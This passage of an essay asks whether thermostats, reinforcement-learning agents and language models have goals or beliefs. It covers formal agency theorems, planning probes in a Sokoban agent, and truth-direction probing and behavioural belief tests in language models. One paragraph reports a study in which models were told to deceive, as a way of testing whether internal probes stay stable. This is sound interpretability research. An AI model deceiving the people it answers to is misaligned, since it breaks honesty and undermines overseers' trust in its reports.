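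That comparison also makes the goal-based description look a little better than it is. An ideal player who wanted to win would sometimes choose a different move from the network, so an accurate description needs either a list of the network's mistakes or an account of how it falls short of ideal play. Working out what an ideal player would do also takes an enormous amount of computing. Orseau and colleagues note that, for an observer with unlimited computing power, a device description can include a fixed program that turns any goal into behaviour. The agent description is then shorter by at most the length of that program. Nozick's Martians would gain little from ascribing goals to a go program. The method is meant to reflect this, because it gives a subjective probability that depends on the observer's knowledge and abilities.

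### A goal for every rule

Simon McGregor, a co-author of "Agents and Devices", later worked with timorl and Virgo on a formal version of the intentional stance. They argue that a theory of agency should cover thermostats even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack something important, because it would still be worth explaining in what sense a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent.

One test models a system as a policy, which gives the probability of each action for any sequence of inputs. It pairs the policy with an imagined environment, called a teleo-environment, that receives the actions, sends back sensor values and sometimes produces a success signal that the system can't detect. If the policy gives the highest possible chance of at least one success, an observer may treat the system as believing that it is in that environment and wanting that success. The environment need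 not be the real one. Requiring only one success suits a hunt better than a heating system, but the test can cover a thermostat if success depends on whether the room is between 19 and 21 °C at a randomly chosen moment.

McGregor and colleagues proved that every deterministic policy is the *uniquely* best way of pursuing a goal in some teleo-environment. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour permanently destroys its chance of success. So a thermostat may believe that it can succeed only if its contact closes at 19 °C and opens at 21 °C, and a light switch may have a similar belief about how it must respond to a finger.

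Less artificial attributions can also fit the same behaviour equally well. If an electrician has connected a thermostat's contact backwards, an observer could say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 °C but falsely believes that furnaces cool rooms. The observer could also say that it knows furnaces warm rooms and wants the temperature to be as far from 20 °C as possible.

McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because behaviour alone can't show that a system belongs to a special class of systems with goals and beliefs. They contrast it with the approach in "Agents and Devices", which would have to overcome this problem. Weighting descriptions by length excludes many contrived goals. The desperate belief about the contact, for instance, is longer than the switching rule because it repeats the whole rule and adds a threat. McGregor and colleagues agree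 that some attributions are more useful than others, but their framework doesn't yet rank them.

### If the furnace cooled the room

Comparing descriptions can also make an accident look like a purpose. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe can be described briefly as trying to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to Orseau and colleagues, and adds that a system with only two possible behaviours leaves almost nothing to compress. It proposes instead that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't fit this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

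Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. Choosing right therefore gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter then puts the cheese on the left with a probability of 0.9 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its choice depended on the expected outcome. Kenton and colleagues represent such changes in a causal graph and give algorithms for finding the decisions and goals in the graph.

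Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still closes its contact at 19 °C and the room keeps getting colder, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about such a heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues take this to show that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them, which is close to Dretske's point about manufacturers.

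Reversing the heater without signaling the change to the thermostat seems fair, because the thermostat's own strip registers that the contact is closed and the temperature keeps falling. People also need to learn that their actions have new effects, but someone who saw only those two facts for an hour would suspect that something was wrong.

Engineers could easily build a controller that responds to this evidence by reversing its rule whenever the room has cooled for an hour with the contact closed. It would need little more than a clock and one extra bit of memory to adapt to the new heater. That bit also fills a gap in McCarthy's account, because it works like a belief about whether calling for heat will warm the room, and evidence can change it. It can also be wrong. If someone leaves a window open in a hard frost, the room may cool while the furnace burns, and the controller will reverse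 its rule even though the furnace still produces heat. One bit probably doesn't make the controller a full believer, but it does give it a belief-like state about the effect of its own actions, which the wall thermostat lacks.

While the householder is still pressing the button, the controller she is training would learn a new rule if the furnace began to cool the room. Once she stops, its rule is fixed. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a policy. They say the training process is an agent, but the frozen policy in general is not. On this test, the trained controller and its exact copies are therefore alike once training is over, whereas Dretske's account gave only the original a belief.

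The observer still has to decide whether to include the designer or the training, and what counts as adapting. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), a policy is adaptive if any change in output counts, but fixed if only a different output for the same input counts. Kenton and colleagues settle this by asking whether the system adapts to changes in what its actions do. Once the observer has drawn a boundary around the device on the wall, an experiment with the heater gives the same result whoever runs it.

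### Many goals and long horizons

Richens and colleagues returned to the 1970 question with a stricter definition of a model. They defined a world model as an approximation of P(s′ | s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. They proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must have such a model encoded in its policy.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and unchanging probabilities, in which the agent can observe everything and can get from any state to any other. The goals can be sequences, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger, and the number of steps in the sequence is its depth, n. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can query its policy can estimate each probability P with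 an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose we ask the agent to try an action n times from the same state. It can aim to get a given result either at most r times or more than r times, and its first move shows which goal it has chosen. When r is small, a competent agent aims for more than r. As r increases, it eventually switches, and we can estimate how often it would get the result from the value of r at which it does. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most about 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and 0.011 for depth 5,001.

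Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer sequences.

The thermostat is far from meeting the condition. Its dial lets the householder choose a temperature but not a sequence such as "first 22 °C, then 18 °C, then 22 °C again", and no setting makes it bet on how often something will happen. At a depth of one, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for goals that its next action must achieve even if its policy reveals nothing about these probabilities. The thermostat's goal takes longer than one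 step, but its rule is nearly as uninformative. The same rule works in a flat that warms up in ten minutes and in a cottage that takes an hour, so nobody could tell from the rule which building the thermostat is in. At most, someone who knows that the thermostat works could infer that a room gets warmer with the contact closed than with it open.

This theorem also doesn't apply to the constant policy that undermined the 1970 theorem, since an agent that always did the same thing would fail to achieve most of the goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything and reduces the range of goals they need to handle. This brings the theorem closer to covering real controllers, which can't detect open windows, but it still doesn't cover a controller with a single goal.

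Encoding a world model in a policy is not quite the same as having beliefs. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Their procedure also recovers the real probabilities, whereas beliefs can be wrong. In a variant they describe, the agent only has to do well by the standards of its own world model, and the same procedure recovers that model even if it is inaccurate. This is closer to belief, but it assumes that the agent has a model.

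### Available, economical or true

Searle could accept all these theorems and still deny that a thermostat has beliefs. Virgo, McGregor and their colleagues show when beliefs can be ascribed to a system without contradiction. Orseau and colleagues estimate whether describing a system by its goal is more economical than describing its mechanism. These results concern how descriptions fit a system, whereas Searle asked what the system has when nobody is describing it.

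Virgo and colleagues suggest that one might remove the observer by considering every possible boundary and goal. But the no-go theorem guarantees that at least one contrived goal will fit any deterministic controller, so the candidates must then be ranked. They could be ranked by description length, as in "Agents and Devices", but that length depends partly on the language and on what the observer may assume without adding to the length. McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs is similarly limited, since it ranks sets of beliefs without showing that any of them is true.

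Virgo and colleagues also mention a biological way of choosing the good set, which is to include the states in which the system continues to exist. An animal that gets too cold dies, so on this view its temperature would matter whatever anyone wanted. A wall thermostat continues to exist in a freezing house, so it would have no goal of its own for the room, and the 20 °C on the dial would matter only to the householder.

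McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't distinguish believing that there are seven biscuits in a jar from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, because both beliefs describe the same state of the jar. Virgo and colleagues' version has the same limitation, since it also represents beliefs as sets of possible states. This is a further problem for anyone who agrees with Searle that beliefs represent things under particular aspects.

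The tests weaken Searle's warning that everything would have a mind without his distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality. The warning holds if every possible ascription counts, since beliefs and goals can be ascribed even to a doorstop. But Orseau and colleagues exclude a falling stone, because wanting to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, and Kenton and colleagues exclude the rock in the pipe. Neither test mentions consciousness or intrinsic intentionality.

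How much the tests show about belief depends on what one already thinks belief is. Dennett's view suggests that a system has a goal if the best description of it includes that goal. On this view, a tie between describing the thermostat with a threshold and describing it with a target may mean that there is no fact about whether it has a goal. For Searle, the tie shows only that two descriptions of a heating control are about equally short.

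## Reactive AI systems and language models compared with the thermostat (2018–2026)

In arguments about AI, people usually bring up the thermostat to make one of two points. Some say that an AI system is only a large thermostat, so it has no beliefs. Others say that if thermostats have beliefs, then AI systems obviously do too, so ascribing beliefs to them is uninformative. Both arguments depend on parity, meaning that the two kinds of machine are alike in whatever matters for belief. Anyone can see how a thermostat works by taking off its cover, but finding out what is inside an AI system takes experiments. Researchers have recently looked there for plans and for a record of what is true.

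### Two arguments from parity

The "only a thermostat" argument starts from the premises that thermostats have no beliefs and that an AI system, like a thermostat, turns inputs into outputs by fixed rules. It also depends on the premise that no arrangement of parts that follow fixed rules could amount to a belief. Dennett's enriched thermostat gives us reason to doubt that premise, which may also rule out beliefs in brains, because nerve cells turn inputs into outputs according to physical laws. Searle could explain why brains are different, since he thought they produce consciousness and that belief depends on it. But his argument would then rest on consciousness, and the comparison with thermostats would add nothing to it.

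A common variant holds that a language model, a program trained to continue text, can't know anything because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, replied that this argument infers how a system works from what its training rewarded. Natural selection rewarded leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about at least some things. A model might likewise keep track of what is true because that helps it predict text. Similarly, we can't infer from the manufacturer's aim of a steady temperature whether a thermostat contains a metal strip or a detailed map of the house. We have to open the case to find that it's a strip. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that we might look inside a language model and find nothing like a belief either.

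McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, so he had already denied the triviality argument's assumption that anything more complex than a thermostat has at least as good a claim to beliefs. A language model could have a weaker claim than a thermostat if its answers to a question changed with every rewording, because no single belief would fit them. Even if both machines have beliefs, it can be informative to say which ones. The triviality argument is right, though, that "this system has beliefs" implies very little by McCarthy's standards, since the system may still have no plans or feelings and no way to notice a mistake.

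### What current theories imply about each machine

Whether either argument works depends partly on what belief is. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examined the main theories to see whether AI systems could have beliefs and desires, and therefore lives that go well or badly. They focused mostly on language agents, which combine a language model with files that record the agent's observations, goals and plans in English. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concluded that almost every theory they considered allows such agents to have beliefs, and some of those theories also allow thermostats to have them.

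Pure interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs if we can interpret it as having them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini noted that some versions might imply that even thermometers have beliefs, and a thermostat is easier to interpret this way because it also controls the heating. Supplemented interpretationism adds a background condition. In the version they attributed to Dennett, ascribing beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because its switching rule explains its behaviour at least as well. In "True Believers", however, Dennett himself included the thermostat among systems that have beliefs.

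Narrow dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to do certain things, not counting dispositions to have conscious experiences. In Robert Stalnaker's version, someone who believes *p* is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if *p* and their other beliefs were true. Someone who desires *p* is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring *p* about if their beliefs were true. A thermostat with a closed contact arguably meets both definitions at once, because its action tends to bring the room to 20 °C if the room is cold and furnaces warm rooms. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote that on this theory a simple reinforcement-learning agent could have beliefs, as long as it responded differently to changes in its environment in a way that promoted its goals. A thermostat also does that, if it has a goal.

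On wide dispositionalism, the dispositions that make up a belief include dispositions to have conscious experiences. According to Eric Schwitzgebel, a person who believes the room is cold is disposed to act in certain ways, draw certain conclusions and feel certain things. A system with only some of these dispositions is a borderline believer, and a language agent without consciousness could be one. A thermostat turns on the heating, but it doesn't fetch a jumper, infer that a window may be open or feel surprised by a warm reading, so it is barely even a borderline believer.

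Curry (2018), in *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, defended a related view that also involves an observer. On his view, to believe something is to live in a pattern of dispositions to act, react, think and feel that an actual belief attributor identifies with taking the world to be some way. He allowed that a cat can believe it is dinner time. McCarthy identified the thermostat's pattern with taking the room to be too cold, so the theory excludes the thermostat only because it doesn't live, think or feel.

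Representationalists require a believer to have internal states that represent what it believes. Fodor proposed in 1987 that these states must be capable of being true or false, that they must have causes and effects, and that the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that language agents clearly meet these conditions, because the English sentences in their files help determine what the agents do.

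An electronic thermostat could pass part of this test too. Suppose its chip writes "The room is too cold" to a file, and the furnace lights whenever the file contains that sentence. The sentence is true or false, and it causes the heat to come on. Searle would object that it has meaning only because people read English, but that is equally true of the sentences in an agent's files. Fodor's condition about everyday psychology separates the two machines better. The agent's sentences about its neighbours can combine with its goals to produce a plan that none of them contains, while the thermostat has only one sentence, which never combines with anything.

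The table gives approximate verdicts. Some are Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own, and the rest come from applying the same definitions to the other machines.

| Theory | Thermostat | Simple reinforcement-learning agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure interpretationism | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its answers fit together |
| Supplemented interpretationism | No, or a tie | Only if its goal explains more than its rule | Probably |
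| Narrow dispositionalism | Yes, if it has a goal | Yes | Yes, as part of a language agent |
| Wide dispositionalism | Barely borderline | Borderline at most | Borderline, unless conscious |
| Representationalism | No | Depends on what is inside | Depends on what is inside; yes for a language agent |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also mentioned psychofunctionalism, which defines belief by its role in an empirical theory of human cognition and might exclude all three machines. Under that theory, the conclusion of the "only a thermostat" argument is correct. The triviality argument is strongest under pure interpretationism. Under representationalism, we can't use the thermostat to settle whether the other two machines have beliefs, because that depends on what they contain.

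### Figdor's literalism

The philosopher Carrie Figdor approached the question by looking at how scientists talk. Biologists write that fruit flies decide, plants prefer some conditions to others, and neurons anticipate rewards. In her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*, Figdor argued that we should take these verbs literally, to mean what they mean when we apply them to people.

Figdor's strongest cases involve mathematical models. Psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model to explain how people choose quickly between two options. In the model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two limits, and the person then makes the corresponding choice. The model also fits fruit flies choosing between odours. She took this as evidence that scientists have discovered decisions in flies, much as they might discover a known chemical in a new place.

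Figdor's examples are living things and their parts, but a shared model could extend to artefacts. The neurons that anticipate rewards fit a model called temporal-difference learning, which researchers also use to train machines. A learner in this model corrects its estimate V of future reward by an error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward it has just received, s and s′ are the situations before and after, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Many reinforcement-learning agents calculate exactly this. Anyone who says literally that a neuron anticipates rewards because it fits the equation needs some further reason to deny that such a program does.

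A thermostat shares the negative feedback model with people, but not the models of estimating future rewards or accumulating noisy evidence. Rosenblueth and his colleagues also found negative feedback in a hand carrying a glass to the mouth. So Figdor's reasoning might support saying literally that a heating system corrects errors in temperature, but it gives less support to saying that the thermostat *believes* the room is cold. None of these models includes a proposition, and a fly can choose an odour in a model's sense without believing anything about odours.

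### Which AI systems only react?

A memoryless policy selects an action from the present input alone. If o is the input and a the action, it is a function a = π(o), and the same input always leads to the same action or the same probabilities. AlphaGo's policy network, which looks only at the position on the board, is of this type. A recurrent policy also has an internal state h, which it updates at each step:

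h′ = f(h, o), a = π(h′)

A wall thermostat is technically recurrent, since its behavior at 20 °C depends on whether its contact is already closed. Its hidden state is one bit. Memory alone therefore can't distinguish AI systems from thermostats.

Language models are harder to classify. A model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and gives each possible next token a probability. A program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out that information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones and from earlier layers to later ones, so there is no loop within a single run. The model stores nothing from one conversation to the next in normal use. It is therefore as reactive as AlphaGo's policy network when treated as a function from text to probabilities.

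But the text grows, and the model writes part of it. A thermostat works in a similar way, because the position of its contact is both its output and its memory. A thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can store far more than the contact can, up to about 16,600 bits.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models use this text as a memory. In one task, a model read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. The model reasoned in writing about how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf, without having to give a number. Smolin and Wilder collected several such pieces of reasoning for each case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. They tested two models on 30 cases in each of three domains, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. About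 half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before.

So a model's written reasoning affects what it says next, and two copies of one model can form different views of the same player. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed another, so the copies usually shared something from their training. This complicates the question of what the believer is, because part of any belief a language model has about the werewolf may belong to the model together with a particular text. A thermostat has a similar division, since the factory fixes its switching rule but the position of its contact changes during the day.

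### Is a thermostat an agent?

Several recent writers exclude the thermostat because it only reacts. According to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), it lacks the internal dynamics that let animals and learning systems evaluate alternatives. The paper also appeals to most people's intuitions, which begs the question against anyone who shares McCarthy's view.

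Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, offered a more detailed theory but did no experiments. He held that an agent must have at least some degree of perception, intent, constraint, feedback and what he called affective-conative inference, which is judging what matters in the present situation. The thermostat is not an agent by this standard because its threshold is fixed, it appraises nothing and its response is wired in. Ferreira called such behaviour "triggered". The thermostat's need for an outside cause does not disqualify it, since in his theory a system that acts only when told can still be an agent.

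It is easy to make a thermostat's threshold depend on the situation, for example by adding a motion sensor so that it lets the room get colder when nobody is home. Ferreira could answer that this is still a fixed rule with one more input. But a trained network is also a fixed rule once its training is over, so he has to explain why some fixed rules count as appraisal. His criterion is that an appraising system estimates what would follow from each behaviour open to it, including doing nothing, before it selects one. A thermostat contains no such estimates. Ferreira's conclusion is about agency, not belief, but we can use his criterion to decide what to look for inside a system.

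### Plans inside a game-playing agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. One push can wedge a box in a corner and make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game over 250 million moves, on 8×8 boards with four boxes. The agent is model-free, meaning it was given no separate model of how the game works to plan with. Its three-layer recurrent network updates its internal state three times before each move.

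Bush and colleagues guessed that if the agent planned, it would keep track, for every square, of the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each value could be up, down, left, right or never. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read part of a network's internal state, to predict these values from the 32 numbers that each layer stores for a square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, which suggests that the agent, not the probes, had computed the values.

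The decoded arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw the agent extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replace a path that turned out to be blocked. When they made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it fifteen extra updates, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

Bush and colleagues then altered the plans. In one set of puzzles, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, compared with 28 to 34 per cent with random patterns of similar size. Getting it to push a box the long way round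 was harder, and worked in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent with random patterns.

Being able to change the agent's behaviour by altering its internal state doesn't by itself distinguish it from a thermostat, since bending a thermostat's strip with a finger also starts the furnace every time. The two differ in what the altered state represents. The strip's curl depends on the current temperature, and no part of the thermostat corresponds to what will happen if the furnace comes on. The agent's arrows represent moves it has not yet made and where the boxes will end up, and they change when a route proves impossible, even though the board has stayed the same.

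The arrows can also be wrong, and their errors don't depend on what a householder wants. For example, a plan may push a box towards a target along a path that a wall blocks. The agent sometimes corrects this mistake about the puzzle before moving. The evidence that it evaluates plans in this way comes mainly from examples, and is less conclusive than the experiments on altering plans. Even if a plan is closer to an intention than to a belief, as a sceptic could say, a plan to push a box to a target is no use unless the path is clear, so the agent's state seems to include something like a belief about the path.

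The agent has a memory, but Bush and colleagues also reported evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without one. That agent uses a ResNet, a type of network that passes each input through many layers and has no recurrent state. If that is right, a system can be reactive, in the sense that it responds only to the present board, and still work out a sequence of moves as it processes that input. Bush and colleagues left open whether agents in general learn to plan.

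### Looking for beliefs in a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether a state inside a language model is like a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: where we expect the model to know the answer, the state should mostly be right.
- Coherence: the state should be roughly consistent, survive rewording and work for combinations such as "*p* and *q*" or "not *p*".
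- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it decides what to output.

A thermostat's strip does well on accuracy and use, because it usually registers correctly whether the room is cold and it controls the furnace. But it has nothing corresponding to "and" or "not" and deals with only one subject, so it can't show coherence or uniformity in any interesting sense. Those two standards could therefore best distinguish a language model from a strip.

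Researchers usually begin by training a probe on the numbers a model computes for each sentence (4,096 at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B). The probe learns to weight these numbers so that true sentences get high totals and false ones get low totals. The weights define what researchers call a truth direction.

Herrmann and Levinstein had found that early probes of this type were unreliable. One method scored over 80 per cent on common facts, but only between 40 and 60 per cent once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They explained that in a typical set of test sentences, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online. The thermostat raises the same problem, because its strip is usually at the same temperature as the room. The negated sentences separated truth from these other properties, just as the candle separated the strip's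 temperature from the room's.

The failure may have come partly from the models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this by training probes on affirmative sentences and applying them to negated ones across increasingly capable models. According to Poulis, Crovella and Terzi's *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the earlier paper found that truth directions carry over well between simple logical forms but less well to broader sets of questions. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) examined what models say rather than their internal states, and found that larger models gave consistent answers about their beliefs more often.

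Poulis and colleagues found that how well a probe handles negated sentences depends on which layer it reads. They scored a probe by how often it rates a random true sentence above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such sentences from the fourth layer on. But from the fourth to the tenth layer it scored close to 0 on negated sentences, meaning it nearly always rated the false sentence above the true one. In the middle layers it began to handle both kinds. So the early layers seem to respond to the form of a sentence, and something closer to its truth appears later.

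Their evidence on uniformity is mixed. In a late layer, a probe trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 scored 0.96 on average on sentences about cities. This is hard to explain without some shared record of correctness, because cities and sums have so little in common on the surface. But a probe trained to check whether two named cities were both in a given country scored only 0.57 when the model had to count how many of five cities were, while a probe trained on the counting task reached 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple sentences about cities also changed the truth direction almost completely. Poulis and colleagues tested only fairly small models and looked for a single straight direction, so their probes could miss other ways a model might represent truth.

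To test use, researchers push the model's internal state along a truth direction and see whether its answers change. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used 200 questions to find the direction and another 617 to test it. The difference between the strongest pushes in opposite directions was 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 points for a random direction. Five more models also showed an effect specific to the learned direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), truth directions affected a model's answers to 1,024 factual questions, and directions specific to one domain had a larger effect than general ones. This supports use but counts somewhat against uniformity.

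*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports no comparable effect for correctness. Pushing the state either way had much the same effect, and the few answers that changed were mostly on a handful of borderline questions. The paper suggests that a single direction can make a model refuse, because a model can always refuse, but can't supply a fact that the model lacks. That explanation is reasonable, and it would also limit what the same method could show about people, since convincing someone that they know the capital of Mongolia doesn't tell them what it is.

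A push may also simply disturb the model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposed comparing a push's effect on the probability of correct words with its effect on the probability of random words. Studies that don't intervene give weaker evidence of use. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) applied Herrmann and Levinstein's standards to its own probes and judged that accuracy and use "seem satisfied" and coherence partly so. Some of its evidence for use was that the probes stayed stable when the researchers told the models to deceive. That suggests the probes detected more than the model's intended answer, but it doesn't show that the state they read guided the answer.

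On use alone, the strip still does better than a language model, since bending it always changes what the furnace does. But a belief normally affects behaviour only in combination with other states. As Herrmann and Levinstein noted, true beliefs help someone who wants to deceive as much as someone who wants to inform, and the two will say different things. So the effects of changing one belief-like state in a complicated system should vary with the rest of the system.

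*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that probing and steering target statistics of the model's answers rather than concepts. On this view, a truth direction might record only which answer the model is about to give, not whether a sentence is true. The 0.96 score across sums and cities doesn't rule this out, because a model may prepare to approve a correct sum in the same way as a correct sentence about Paris. Probes that stay stable during deception are harder to reconcile with this view.

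### One number behind sixteen answers

Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside language models partly because they thought the models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. A person who prefers a bet on rain to a bet on sunshine probably thinks rain is more likely, but a language model can't collect winnings, so its choice of bet may not show what it believes. Smolin and Wilder nevertheless tried to infer beliefs from behaviour alone. Besides the Werewolf games, they used decisions about testing patients for kidney disease and predictions of the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases in each domain, they gave a model sixteen separate prompts. In some they asked how likely something was, and in others they asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out or take a bet at given odds.

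If the model has a belief about whether the player is the werewolf, a single number, its degree of belief, should account for all sixteen answers. Smolin and Wilder estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They measured how often the predictions put cases in the right order, where guessing would give 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Using two numbers for each case did not detectably improve the predictions.

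The weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. Someone who only wants to maximise the expected payoff would accept a bet that wins two points or loses one whenever the probability of winning is above a third. Offering that bet is therefore equivalent to setting a rule to act above one third. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was worded as a bet, while the strongest model acted almost the same under both wordings.

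These results are a good answer to the triviality argument. The weaker models are also far more complex than a thermostat, so if exceeding a thermostat's complexity were enough for having beliefs, they would have done as well as the stronger ones. Because a system can fail this test, attributing beliefs to one that passes is informative.

A thermostat could still do very well on part of the test. Suppose an engineer connects sixteen lamps to the strip, each of which lights at a slightly different temperature. One number, the curl of the strip, would predict all sixteen lamps almost perfectly, and better than one number would predict the outputs of any language model. Turning the dial could even be equivalent to instructing a model to act at a different threshold. So finding one number that accounts for many of a system's outputs doesn't show that the system differs from a thermostat.

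Smolin and Wilder's further tests do show a difference between the models and the sixteen lamps. They fitted their account of how a model's beliefs lead to decisions on two domains and used it to predict decisions in a third. The predictions remained highly accurate for the best models, so knowing how such a model acts on its estimate of who the werewolf is helps predict how it will act on its estimate of whether a patient has kidney disease. The lamps allow no similar prediction, because the strip responds only to temperature. The model also has to extract each estimate from a different text, whereas the temperature bends the strip directly.

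Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. Searle would probably have done so, because the experiments do not concern consciousness or intrinsic intentionality. The argument that language models lack beliefs because they are only large thermostats is harder to defend, since it depends on a likeness that was not found in the experiments.
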